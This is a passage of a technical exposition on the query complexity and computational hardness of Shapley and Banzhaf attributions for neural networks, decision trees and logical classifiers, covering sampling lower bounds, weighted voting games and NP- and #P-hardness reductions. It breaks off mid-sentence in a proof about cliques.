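Lower bounds for randomised algorithms usually rest on Andrew Yao's principle. A randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. If it fails with probability at most δ on every game, it also fails with probability at most δ on a game drawn from any distribution, so at least one of the deterministic algorithms must meet the same bound on that distribution. To prove a lower bound, it is therefore enough to find one distribution of games on which every deterministic algorithm with few queries fails with probability greater than δ.

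Wang and Jia use two families of games. In the first, player n is a dummy, so its Banzhaf value is 0. In the second, player n is critical for a fraction 2ε of the coalitions of the other players and makes no difference to the rest, so its Banzhaf value is 2ε. They choose a family by tossing a fair coin, then draw a game from it at random.

An estimator with an error below ε has to tell the two families apart, and for that it must find at least one coalition in which player n is critical. Each query finds one with probability at most 2ε, so m queries succeed with probability at most 2mε. Without a success, the estimator can only guess, and it fails with a total probability of at least (1 − 2mε)/2. Keeping this below δ requires

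m ≥ (1 − 2δ)/(2ε)

For ε = δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 9 queries, compared with an upper bound of about 2,950 for one player. Wang and Jia point out that their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Bachrach and colleagues had used the same approach to ask how accurate an algorithm can be when it makes polynomially many queries in n. In their distribution, the player is critical in randomly chosen middle coalitions or in none. They conclude that no randomised algorithm with this many queries reaches superpolynomial accuracy, meaning an error that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n, such as 2^(−√n). Sampling can reach an error of one over any chosen polynomial, so it is optimal if we distinguish only between polynomial and superpolynomial accuracy. The proofs cover only the Banzhaf value, which Bachrach and colleagues chose because it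 is easier to analyse.

### Where the factor 1/ε² comes from

In Wang and Jia's games, finding a single critical coalition is enough to determine the answer, but not when the value to be estimated is close to 1/2.

Let v(S) be 0 for every coalition without player n. For each coalition with player n, let v(S) be the result of one separate toss of a biased coin. The coin shows 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the estimator is not given this probability. With many players, the Banzhaf value of player n is almost exactly this probability, so an estimator with an error below ε can identify the coin. But m queries reveal at most m tosses, even if the estimator chooses each coalition based on earlier answers. The average of m tosses fluctuates by about 1/(2√m), which is small compared with ε only if m is well above 1/(4ε²). For ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, even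 the best possible test needs about 270 tosses.

Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved a general version for the average of a function f over all strings of n bits. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, ε is at most 1/8 and n is large enough, the number of queries must be at least

(1/(4ε²)) · ln( 1/(8e√π · δ) )

for any sampler that always makes the same number of queries. A similar bound holds for the average number of queries if the number varies. The formula gives a positive number only for δ below about 0.026. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, it gives 326 queries, while Hoeffding's inequality asks for 1,520 samples when marginal contributions lie between 0 and 1. The result carries over to Banzhaf values by setting v(S) = 0 without player n and v(S) = f(the other members of S) with player n, since the average of f is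 then β_n.

Estimating a single Banzhaf value therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, and Wang and Jia's lower bound can be tightened. The coin game also works for Shapley values if n is much larger than 1/ε. The smallest and largest coalitions each have a weight of 1/n, so the correction is of order 1/n.

The two lower bounds apply to values of different sizes. If a player's marginal contributions are all 0 or 1, their variance is β(1 − β). Estimating β to within ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² samples when β is close to 1/2, but only about 1/ε when β is close to ε. This may partly explain why Bachrach and colleagues, who simulated weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, typically needed only about a quarter of the number of samples calculated from Hoeffding's inequality.

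A variant of the coin game covers all n players at once. One player is chosen in secret, and each coalition's value is a coin toss that gives 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if the coalition contains this player and 1/2 − ε if it does not. The secret player's Banzhaf value is about 2ε and all the others are about 0, so estimates with errors below ε identify the secret player. Identifying the player takes log₂ n bits of information, and each toss provides at most about 2.9 · ε² bits. A sampler therefore needs at least on the order of log(n)/ε² queries, which matches Wang and Jia's upper bound for sample reuse up to a constant factor. For 100 players and ε = δ = 0.05, this argument gives a minimum of about 830 queries, while 6,640 are known to suffice.

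Reducing the length of the error vector to ε also takes at least on the order of n/ε² queries, so for a fixed δ the bound of Li and colleagues has the right dependence on n and ε. To see why, suppose each player has a secret sign and shifts the coin's probability by about ε/√n, in the direction of the sign if present and against it if absent. An error vector of length well below ε would reveal most of the signs, but each query gives only about ε²/n of information about each sign. *Kernel Banzhaf* cites a similar lower bound, for linear regression, that leaves only a factor of log n to improve in its own guarantee. That bound concerns the quality of the regression fit, which is not quite the same as the error in the attributions.

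### A single neuron can be a hard game

None of these bounds automatically applies to neural networks. Describing an arbitrary win-or-lose game takes 2^n bits, one per coalition, while a network can be described by a comparatively short list of weights. Bachrach and colleagues state that their bounds do not hold for special cases in which the game has a succinct representation.

Restricting the class of games can greatly reduce the number of queries a sampler needs. *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* (Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, 2012) gives an FPRAS for Shapley values in monotone supermodular games. In these games, adding a player never lowers v, and a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. The paper also shows that both conditions are necessary, and a neural network generally satisfies neither.

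The following construction is a derivation, not a published theorem. It uses a single threshold neuron. Let the baseline be all zeros and the input all ones. A secret pattern over k players other than player n specifies which a of them must be present and which k − a must be absent. Player n and the a players who must be present get weight 1, those who must be absent get weight −1, and everyone else gets weight 0. With a threshold of a + 1, the neuron fires only if player n is present and the k players match the pattern exactly.

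Player n is critical in a fraction 2^−k of the coalitions of the other players, so β_n = 2^−k. For k = 20 this is about one in a million, and a uniform sample of 10,000 coalitions has about a 99% chance of containing none in which player n is critical. In that case the estimate is exactly 0.

Choosing coalitions more cleverly does not help much. Even if an algorithm knows which k players matter, each query tests at most one of the 2^k patterns. Raising the threshold by 1 gives a neuron that never fires, and the algorithm cannot tell the two neurons apart until it tests the one pattern that makes the original fire. By Yao's principle, it therefore needs at least (1 − 2δ)/(2ε) queries, the same bound as before, with 2ε = 2^−k. For k = 20 and δ = 0.05, that is about 940,000. If k grows faster than log n, the value is superpolynomially small and polynomially many queries cannot distinguish it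 from zero. The limit that Bachrach and colleagues found for arbitrary games therefore holds even for a single neuron with weights −1, 0 and 1.

The Shapley value depends on the pattern. In a random order of joining, player n is critical if all a required players come earlier and all k − a forbidden ones come later, so

φ_n = 1 / ( (k + 1) · C(k, a) )

For k = 20, this is 1/21 if the pattern requires all 20 players or forbids all of them, and about 2.6 · 10^−7 if it requires 10 and forbids the other 10. Permutation sampling finds the first kind of pattern within a few dozen sampled orders but will practically never find the second. The average Shapley value over all 2^20 patterns is exactly 2^−20, the same as the Banzhaf value.

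Negative weights are not essential. If the neuron simply required all 20 players, the full coalition would fire it, and removing players one at a time would show which of them matter. A harder case has 21 players and a threshold of 121. Ten secretly chosen players have weight 12, ten others have weight 11, and the last has weight 1. Any 11 of the first 20 players reach the threshold. Any ten of them fall short, even with the last player added, unless they are the ten secret ones, whose weights add up to 120. The last player is thus critical in only one coalition, and there are C(20, 10) = 184,756 equally plausible candidates for it.

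An estimate of 0 meets any reasonable additive tolerance in these cases, but a user cannot tell from it whether the network contains a rare trigger. If someone has hidden such a trigger, sampled attributions are unlikely to reveal it.

Somewhat larger networks can also reproduce the coin game. Such a network converts a coalition to a number, evaluates a polynomial with m random coefficients at that number in a finite field, and outputs 1 if the result lies in a fixed set containing a fraction 1/2 + ε of the field. Any m values of the polynomial are statistically independent, so the answers to m queries have exactly the same distribution as m tosses of real coins. A network of polynomial size can do this arithmetic, and the coefficients take about m · n bits. With 100 players and the 270 tosses from above, that is about 27,000 bits, much less than the weights of most networks in use. A randomised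 estimator that must work for every network of this size and kind therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. However, these networks are built to be difficult, and networks trained on data may be much easier.

The task is easier if the network accepts arbitrary numbers, not only mixtures of the input and the baseline. For a bare neuron with weights −1, 0 and 1, one can find the sign of an input's weight by setting that input to a very large positive or negative number, player n's input to 1 and the rest to zero. About 2n such queries reveal the whole pattern of weights. This method fails if the network has a first layer that rounds every input to 0 or 1.

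### One list of coalitions for all small networks

The lower bound for deterministic algorithms behaves very differently. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network, input and baseline together take s bits to write down. They can then define at most 2^s different games. The argument that follows is again a derivation, though it combines two standard tools.

Draw m coalitions uniformly and use the version of sample reuse that divides by m/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for one player in one game is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). Adding this up over n players and 2^s games gives a total below 1 as soon as

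m > 2 · (s · ln 2 + ln 2n) / ε²

If a random list of m coalitions has a probability below 1 of giving a bad estimate for some player in some of these games, then at least one list gives good estimates for every player in all of them. An algorithm that always uses this list needs no randomness. For Shapley values, a list of m player orders works, and each order takes about n evaluations.

For example, for a network with 10,000 parameters and 100 input features, all of 8 bits, s is 81,600 including the input and the baseline. At ε = 0.05, the list then has about 45 million coalitions. That is far more than the 6,640 random coalitions that suffice for any single network with 95% confidence, but far fewer than 2^100. The exponential lower bound for deterministic algorithms therefore fails for networks of moderate size. Its proof uses more games than small networks can represent, because with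 100 other players, specifying which middle coalitions win takes about 10^29 bits.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study a closely related problem, in which an auditor queries a company's model to estimate its demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. A Banzhaf value has the same form, with the coalitions that contain player i as one group and those that don't as the other. Yan and Zhang prove that a deterministic auditor needs at most O(ln|H|/ε²) queries, where |H| is the number of models the company might be using. For 2^s models this is of order s/ε², as above.

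They also consider a company that replaces its model after the audit with another that gives the same answers to the same queries. Random sampling doesn't protect against this, and in one of their examples the company can shift the result by up to 1/2. The fixed list does protect against it as long as the new network also fits into s bits, because the same answers give the same estimate, which is within ε of the truth for both networks.

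Any deterministic algorithm that makes m queries fails on some network with one hidden layer of m + 1 neurons. The construction starts by running the algorithm with every query answered by 0 and recording the coalitions it queries. Each of these coalitions gets a hidden neuron, with weights of 1 for members and −1 for non-members, that fires only for that coalition. One more hidden neuron fires when player n is present. The output neuron fires if player n is present and the coalition is not one of those recorded. This network outputs 0 on every query, so the algorithm cannot distinguish it from a network that never fires, even though player n's Banzhaf value is close to 1. A deterministic algorithm therefore needs at least roughly as many queries as the network has hidden neurons, whereas the number a randomised algorithm needs does not grow with the network's width.

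For arbitrary games, some randomness is unavoidable. Canetti and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of coin tosses a sampler needs. For 100 players, 6,640 queries and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is nearly 90 tosses, while drawing 6,640 uniform coalitions uses 664,000. Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* describes an explicit algorithm that needs only about n tosses, plus terms logarithmic in 1/ε and 1/δ, while keeping the number of queries at the optimal order. Canetti and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over all functions, much like the argument above, to show that a limited collection of random seeds works for every 0/1 function. If there are only 2^s functions and the sampler makes more queries, a single seed works for all of them.

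The argument proves that a good list exists but does not identify one. A random list is very likely to be good. In the example, adding about 5,500 coalitions reduces the chance that it fails for even one network to one in a thousand. Checking a particular list would require going through all 2^s games. Yan and Zhang's optimal deterministic auditor has a similar problem, because it plans each query by looking ahead through every way the answers could narrow down the possible models, which they describe as computationally intractable. Constructing good lists efficiently for all networks of polynomial size is a derandomisation problem, and a solution would prove limits on the power of small circuits that complexity theorists have been unable to prove for decades.

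## Does knowing the network's weights make exact values easy to compute?

Knowing the weights makes exact values easy to compute for some neurons. An algorithm that can only query the neuron with a secret pattern over 20 players needs about 940,000 queries to find out whether player n matters, while anyone who can see the weights can read off the pattern and calculate player n's exact Shapley value. This works because that neuron is very simple, but for threshold neurons in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact values from the weights unless P = NP, meaning that every yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs can also be answered quickly.

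### A council member without influence

A threshold neuron with positive weights is a weighted voting game. One well-known example is the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A qualified majority on a proposal from the European Commission was 12 of the 17 votes. This voting rule corresponds to a neuron with weights 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and threshold 12, with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros.

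Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes. The others all had even numbers of votes, so their total could never be 11, and Luxembourg was a dummy player.

| Member | Votes | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy | 4 each | 5/16 each | 7/30 each |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 each | 3/16 each | 3/20 each |
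| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here the proof is quick because five of the weights are even. Usually there is no such shortcut. Deciding whether some of the integers in a given list add up to a given target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

Any subset-sum problem can be reduced to testing whether one input of a neuron is a dummy, meaning that it never changes the output. Suppose we want to know whether some of the positive integers a_1, …, a_m add up to T. We give a neuron the weights a_1, …, a_m and 1, and the threshold T + 1. The input with weight 1 changes the output only when the other active inputs' weights add up to exactly T, so it is a dummy if and only if no subset adds up to T. A polynomial-time test for dummies would therefore solve subset-sum in polynomial time. Marzouk and colleagues cite Freixas and colleagues (2011) for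 the result that deciding whether a player in a weighted voting game is a dummy is coNP-complete. In a neuron with positive weights, only dummies have a Shapley or Banzhaf value of zero, so testing whether a value is zero is just as hard.

Computing exact values for a single neuron is hard because its weights can have many digits. If the weights are small, one can list all the totals that coalitions can reach and easily compute exact values.

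### Counting the critical coalitions

Prasad and Kelly showed in 1990 that computing Banzhaf values in weighted voting games is #P-hard, and Deng and Papadimitriou showed the same for Shapley values in 1994. Both results came long before anyone used these values to explain neural networks.

The subset-sum neuron shows why exact Banzhaf values are hard to compute even when the weights are known. If N subsets of a_1, …, a_m add up to T, the input with weight 1 changes the output in N of the 2^m coalitions of the other inputs. Its Banzhaf value is therefore N/2^m. Computing this value exactly gives N, the number of solutions to the subset-sum problem, which is #P-hard to compute.

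The Shapley value weights coalitions by size, so it does not reveal N directly. One way around this is to make all the relevant coalitions the same size. Choose a number M larger than the sum of all the a_j, and replace each input with weight a_j by two inputs with weights

M·4^j + a_j and M·4^j

Keep the input with weight 1, and set the threshold so that this input changes the output only when the others add up to exactly M·(4 + 4² + … + 4^m) + T. To reach this total, a coalition must contain exactly one input from each pair, and the a_j it includes must add up to T. There are N such coalitions, each with m of the 2m other inputs, so the Shapley value of the input with weight 1 is

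φ = N · (m!)² / (2m + 1)!

Computing this value exactly would again give N. The new weights have only about 2m more binary digits than M, so the construction takes polynomial time.

These worst-case results show that no polynomial-time algorithm computes exact values for every threshold neuron, assuming the usual complexity conjectures. They don't establish how often training produces weights that make exact values hard to compute. They also apply only to exact values, and sampling still gives good additive approximations.

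### From threshold neurons to ordinary networks

Most networks in use have neurons that respond gradually. A sigmoid neuron applies the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, to its weighted sum. Every input with a nonzero weight therefore affects the output, even if it would be a dummy in the corresponding voting game. Marzouk and colleagues deal with this by making the sigmoid very steep.

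Their reduction starts from a weighted voting game with positive integer weights w_j and quota q, and builds the neuron

f(x) = σ( a · (Σ_j w_j x_j − q + 1/2) ), with a = 2 · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

A coalition's total weight is an integer, so it is either at most q − 1 or at least q. The slope a is just large enough that the output is at most ε in the first case and at least 1 − ε in the second.

Suppose player i is a dummy in the voting game. Adding i to a coalition never turns a loss into a win, so it raises the neuron's output by less than ε, and φ_i is below ε. If i is not a dummy, there is at least one coalition in which i turns a loss into a win and raises the output by at least 1 − 2ε. Every coalition has a weight of at least 1/K in the Shapley average, where K = n · C(n − 1, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋), and no contribution is negative. Therefore

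φ_i ≥ (1 − 2ε)/K

With ε = 1/(K + 3), the right-hand side is greater than ε, so checking whether φ_i exceeds ε shows whether i is a dummy. The published proof uses ε = 1/(K + 1) and puts the rise in output at 1 − ε. This is an error, because the outputs before and after i joins can both be off by ε. Using ε = 1/(K + 3) corrects it, and the theorem still holds.

For the 1958 council, K is 60, ε is 1/63 (about 0.0159) and the slope is about 8.25. Luxembourg's Shapley value in the sigmoid neuron is about 0.0034 instead of zero. If Luxembourg had been able to change the result of even one vote, its value would have been at least 0.0161.

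The slope grows only about linearly with n, so the reduction takes polynomial time. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the baseline Shapley values of sigmoid networks exactly, unless P = NP. Sigmoid outputs are usually irrational, so "exactly" here means to a number of digits proportional to n, which is more digits than sampling can provide in polynomial time.

The counting results also carry over to sigmoid neurons. If the slope is steep enough for ε = 2^−(n+2), the sigmoid neuron's Banzhaf values are close enough to the threshold neuron's that rounding them gives N. The same argument works for Shapley values in the neuron with paired inputs. Computing exact baseline values is therefore #P-hard for sigmoid networks.

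Networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, don't even need an approximation. For an integer total s, the expression

ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q)

is 0 if s is at most q − 1 and 1 if s is at least q. Two hidden units are therefore enough to reproduce any weighted voting game. Marzouk and colleagues use a recurrent ReLU network, which reads its inputs one at a time. It adds w_j to a running total whenever input j is 1, and compares the total with q at the end.

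Exact values can be hard to compute even with small weights if the network has a hidden layer of threshold neurons. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether m clauses can all be true at once, where each clause is an OR of three variables or negated variables. A network can encode these clauses with one hidden neuron per clause, which fires when the clause is true. For "A or B or not C", that neuron fires when x_A + x_B − x_C is at least 0. The output neuron fires if all m hidden neurons fire and one extra input is on. All the weights are −1, 0 or 1.

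The extra input's Banzhaf value is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, and its Shapley value is positive exactly when at least one assignment does. This construction adapts one that Marzouk and colleagues use for random forests, which combine decision trees by majority vote. Their forest has one tree for each of the formula's m clauses and m − 1 trees that always output 0, so it outputs 1 only if all m clause trees do. Each tree is easy to explain by itself, but the majority vote, a threshold on the sum of the trees' outputs, makes the forest hard to explain.

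### Shapley values and the expected output

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing Shapley values for any model f with discrete inputs is as hard as computing its expected output E[f], up to polynomial factors. The result covers both the interventional and conditional value functions, which are the same when features are independent.

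By the efficiency property, the Shapley values add up to f(x) − E[f], so running the network on x and subtracting all n Shapley values from the output gives E[f].

The other direction uses e_i(p), the average contribution of i when every other feature joins with probability p. A feature that has not joined gets a random value from its distribution, so

e_i(p) = (expected output with feature i fixed at x_i) − (expected output with feature i drawn at random)

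Both terms are expected outputs of the same network with independent features, and only the feature probabilities differ from the original ones. For example, a feature that originally matched x with probability r now matches it with probability p + (1 − p)r.

The Shapley value is the average of e_i(p) over all p from 0 to 1. Since e_i is a polynomial in p of degree at most n − 1, its values at n different points determine it. An algorithm can therefore compute 2n expected outputs, two at each point, fit the polynomial to their n differences, and integrate it from 0 to 1. Van den Broeck and colleagues use the same interpolation with z = p/(1 − p) in place of p, and solve a linear system for the total contribution at each coalition size.

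The neuron with weights 4, 2, 1, 1 and threshold 5 is small enough to do this by hand. With four inputs, e_i has degree at most 3, and the average of any such polynomial over the interval from 0 to 1 is

( e(0) + 3·e(1/3) + 3·e(2/3) + e(1) ) / 8

The second input has weight 2. At p = 1/3, the neuron fires with probability 9/27 if this input is on and 5/27 if it is off, so e(1/3) = 4/27. At p = 2/3, the probabilities are 18/27 and 16/27, so e(2/3) = 2/27. The input makes no difference at p = 0 or p = 1, so e(0) = e(1) = 0. The formula gives (12/27 + 6/27)/8 = 1/12, which is the input's Shapley value.

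This direction of the argument also works for baseline games, where a "random draw" always returns the baseline value. The efficiency direction doesn't establish hardness there, because it recovers only the network's output on the baseline, which a single run also gives. Baseline values therefore needed separate hardness proofs, such as the reduction from voting games.

For several kinds of model, the equivalence immediately gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The expected output of a linear regression is its output on the average input. The expected output of a decision tree is the sum, over its leaves, of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. For an ensemble that averages or sums its trees, the expected output is the average or sum of the trees' expected outputs.

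By contrast, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the expected output of logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum, is #P-hard, even if every feature is an independent fair coin flip. They reduce from counting the ways to split a list of integers into two groups with equal sums. To see the connection, suppose the integers add up to 2T. A steep sigmoid centred at T − 1/2 has an expected output very close to the fraction of subsets with a sum of at least T, and one centred at T + 1/2 gives the fraction with a sum of at least T + 1. The difference is very close to the fraction with a sum of exactly T, so rounding gives the number of equal splits.

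A logistic regression is a single sigmoid neuron, so the result extends to sigmoid networks of any depth. For logistic regression itself, exact values are easy to compute if we explain the weighted sum (the log-odds) instead of the probability. The Shapley value of feature i is then w_i times the difference between x_i and the feature's average. This may not answer the user's question, since the same change in log-odds can mean a large change in probability for one applicant and almost none for another. In a network with hidden layers, the log-odds are usually not linear in the inputs, so explaining them doesn't avoid the problem.

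For a network that outputs 0 or 1, even deciding whether the expected output is above zero is hard in general, because it amounts to asking whether the network ever outputs 1. Marzouk and colleagues use this to prove that computing exact Shapley values is hard for recurrent ReLU networks with independent features. Their proof uses the NP-hard closest string problem, which asks whether some string differs from each string in a given list in at most k positions. Their network reads a candidate string, counts its differences from each string on the list, and outputs 1 if every count is at most k and 0 otherwise. If the network's Shapley values sum to f(x), the expected output is zero and no such string exists.

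### Banzhaf values need only two expected outputs

The Banzhaf value is e_i(1/2), so computing it requires no interpolation. Barceló and colleagues show that it is the difference between two expected outputs, where each of the other features keeps its value from x with probability 1/2. For the second input of the small neuron, the probability of firing is 1/2 with the input on and 3/8 with it off, so its Banzhaf value is 1/8. Computing the Banzhaf interaction between two features requires four expected outputs, however many other features there are.

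If expected outputs are available, computing a Banzhaf value therefore takes about 1/n as much computation as computing a Shapley value. But computing it this way is still intractable if each of the two expected outputs it needs takes exponential time. Other methods don't avoid this difficulty, because Barceló and colleagues show that E[f] can be computed from polynomially many Banzhaf values, so an efficient method for Banzhaf values would also give an efficient method for E[f].

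This result for Shapley values follows from efficiency, which Banzhaf values don't satisfy. Let g(p) be the expected output when each feature keeps its value from x with probability p and is otherwise drawn at random. Then g(0) = E[f], g(1) = f(x), and the slope g′(p) is the sum of e_i(p) over all features. The Shapley values add up to the average slope, g(1) − g(0). The Banzhaf values add up to the slope at a single point, g′(1/2), which is not enough to find g(0).

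The solution is to compute Banzhaf values for several data distributions. If each random draw is replaced by the value from x with probability t, the Banzhaf values add up to

(1 − t) · g′((1 + t)/2)

Doing this for n different values of t gives the slope at n points. The slope is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so interpolation recovers it everywhere, including between 0 and 1/2. Subtracting its integral from f(x) gives E[f]. This takes n² Banzhaf values in total.

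Barceló and colleagues prove that, with independent features, computing a weighted average of marginal contributions is equivalent to computing expected outputs if the weights depend only on coalition size and are positive for the empty coalition. Shapley and Banzhaf values both meet these conditions, so for a given class of models, either both can be computed exactly in polynomial time or both are intractable.

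If the empty coalition has no positive weight, an attribution can be easy to compute for every network. For example, if all the weight is on the full coalition of other features, the attribution measures only what happens when feature i is redrawn and the other features keep their values from x. For a feature with ten possible values, that takes at most ten runs of the network. This attribution misses any effect that appears only when several features change together.

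### How much depends on the value function

The following table shows how hard it is to compute exact Shapley values for sigmoid networks and for single decision trees. A hidden Markov model generates features in sequence, with probabilities that depend on a changing hidden state. It can represent both independent features and any dataset.

| Value function | Source of the absent features | Sigmoid network | Decision tree |
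|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed input | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Interventional | independent features | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Interventional | a dataset | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Interventional | hidden Markov model | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Conditional | independent features | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Conditional | a dataset | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Conditional | hidden Markov model | #P-hard | #P-hard |

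The corresponding table in Marzouk and colleagues gives weaker results for some of these cases, such as NP-hardness for sigmoid networks with independent features. It has no entry for sigmoid networks with the conditional value function and a dataset. The stronger entries follow from Van den Broeck and colleagues' theorems and, for baseline values and interventional values with a dataset, from the steeper sigmoid above.

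For networks, choosing a different value function does not make exact values easy to compute, and neither does asking for global attributions, which average the Shapley values of many inputs. Marzouk and colleagues point out that the average over a single input is that input's attribution, so global attributions are no easier to compute in general.

Decision trees are easy in the baseline game because each leaf can be handled separately. A mixture of x and the baseline z reaches a given leaf only if a particular set of features comes from x and another set comes from z. Any remaining features either don't appear on the path to the leaf or pass its tests with both values. If the leaf has value c and the two sets contain a and b features, the leaf adds

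c · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

to the Shapley value of each feature in the first set, and subtracts

c · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

from that of each feature in the second. Adding this up over all leaves gives the exact values, and averaging over the rows of a dataset gives the interventional values. One could also write a network with n binary inputs as a decision tree, but the tree might need as many as 2^n leaves.

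Marzouk and colleagues extend the interventional result for trees from datasets to hidden Markov models. They write the tree, the data distribution and the Shapley weights as products of small matrices and combine them in polynomial time. The method also covers linear regression and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs.

With the conditional value function, the difficulty can come entirely from the data distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this with a model that outputs one of its features. Suppose this feature is whether a patient has a certain disease, and the other features are symptoms that are independent of one another once we know whether the patient has it (a naive Bayes distribution). Although the model's output doesn't depend on the symptoms, deciding whether the Shapley value of the disease feature exceeds a given number is NP-hard.

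Bayes' rule explains why. Each observed symptom adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the disease, so for a coalition S of symptoms,

v(S) = σ( w_0 + Σ_{i∈S} w_i )

where w_0 is the log-odds before any symptoms are known. This is the baseline game of a sigmoid neuron. The conditional value function has turned a trivial model into a neuron whose weights come from the data.

When a dataset replaces the naive Bayes distribution, computing each v(S) takes one pass over the rows, because v(S) is the average output over the rows that match x on S, or zero if there are none. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the Shapley values is still #P-hard, again even for a model that outputs a single feature. Their proof relates the values to the number of ways to choose rows and features so that every chosen row matches x on every chosen feature. The expected output over the dataset takes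 only one pass to compute, so the equivalence between Shapley values and expected outputs no longer holds once features depend on each other.

This result affects TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for explaining decision trees. In 2020, Lundberg and colleagues presented a version of it as an exact polynomial-time method for computing conditional values under a data distribution defined by the tree itself. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example in which this version returns wrong values. The tree that defines the distribution can represent any dataset, so a corrected version that still ran in polynomial time would solve a #P-hard problem in polynomial time. The interventional version is unaffected and computes exact values for a background dataset in polynomial time.

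## Which approximations stay hard even though sampling works?

Sampling estimates the Shapley and Banzhaf values of any fast network to within a fixed additive error. It gives no such guarantee for relative error. A relative error of ρ on a value φ is an additive error of ρ·|φ|, so Hoeffding's inequality asks for

m ≥ 2 · ln(2/δ) / (ρφ)²

samples. For a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, that is about 74,000 samples if the value is 0.1, 740 million if it is 0.001, and more than 10^32 if it is 2^−49. Sampling therefore achieves a good relative error in polynomial time as long as the value is at least one over some polynomial in n. The hardness results below concern games in which a value, or the difference between two values, is exponentially small.

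### One neuron is enough

An approximation with a relative error below 100% can test whether a value is zero, so for a threshold neuron with positive weights it could decide whether an input is a dummy, which is a coNP-complete problem. If a polynomial-time randomised algorithm could do this, then NP = RP, so fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Researchers generally believe that NP ≠ RP, in which case even a single neuron with large integer weights has no FPRAS for its Shapley or Banzhaf values. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* also cites an earlier proof that approximating a neuron's Shapley values within a constant factor is intractable unless P = NP.

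Relative approximation is also hard for sigmoid neurons with positive weights, even though they give every input a positive value rather than an exact zero. Marzouk and colleagues leave the approximability of Shapley values to future work, but a steeper version of their sigmoid neuron shows this. In their construction, a dummy's value is below ε and any other input's value is at least (1 − 2ε)/K, where K depends only on the number of inputs. The slope of the sigmoid grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so we can make ε much smaller than 1/K. For the 1958 council, a slope of about 28 gives ε = 10^−6. Luxembourg's Shapley value is then below 0.000001, but it would be at least 0.0166 if Luxembourg could change the result of even one vote. Any estimate with a fixed relative error below 100% distinguishes these cases if the sigmoid is steep enough.

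Additive approximation also becomes hard if the permitted error is exponentially small. In the subset-sum neuron, where the Banzhaf value is N/2^m, any estimate with an error below 2^−(m+1) is enough to recover N by rounding. In some other games, the exact value can be too long for any polynomial-time algorithm to write down. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026), which treats training examples as players, proves that the exact value can take exponentially many bits under a squared loss.

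### Easy to count, hard to attribute

The neuron is hard to approximate because its weights have many digits. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) shows the same obstacle for classifiers that are logical formulas and contain no large numbers. The inputs to these formulas are independent fair coin flips, so the interventional and conditional value functions coincide.

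The chosen formulas are ORs of ANDs because counting the solutions of such a formula is #P-hard but has an FPRAS. If every AND contains at most two variables, ordinary sampling is enough, because any single AND is true for at least 1/4 of all inputs. The fraction of solutions is then at least 1/4, so an additive error of 0.0025 is a relative error of at most 1%.

But a Shapley value is an average of differences between such fractions. If the formula is true with probability 0.999999 when a feature is on and 0.999998 when it is off, estimates of both probabilities to within 1% are too coarse to detect the difference. The same problem affects the Banzhaf value, which Barceló and colleagues write as the difference between two expected outputs.

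Arenas and colleagues first give a short proof that uses the zero test. They take any OR of ANDs, add "or x" for a new variable x, and explain an input in which x is 1. Changing x from 0 to 1 changes the output only where the original formula is false, so the Shapley value of x is zero exactly when the original formula is true for every input. Deciding whether the formula is true for every input is coNP-complete.

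This proof requires negated variables, because without them the all-zeros input always makes the formula false, so the value of x is never zero. Arenas and colleagues still prove that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time randomised algorithm achieves any fixed relative error below 100%, even for formulas with no negated variables and at most two variables per AND. This is stronger than ruling out an FPRAS, which must achieve every relative error.

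### The proof through cliques

The proof starts from a graph. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two nodes share an edge. It is NP-hard to tell graphs that have a clique of m nodes from graphs in which no clique has more than m/3 nodes, even if every graph is known to be one of these two kinds.

Arenas and colleagues turn each node into a variable and add the AND "a and b" for every two nodes a and b that do not share an edge. The formula is then false exactly when the variables that are on form a clique. For example, if a graph has nodes A, B and C and its only edge joins A and B, the formula is

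(A and C) or (B and C)

It is false for five of the eight inputs, which correspond to the cliques ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, B}.

They again attach "or x", and explain the input in which every variable, including x, is 1. If each of the other features joins with probability p and is otherwise a coin flip, it is on with probability (1 + p)/2. The feature x changes the average output by half the probability that the formula is false, so

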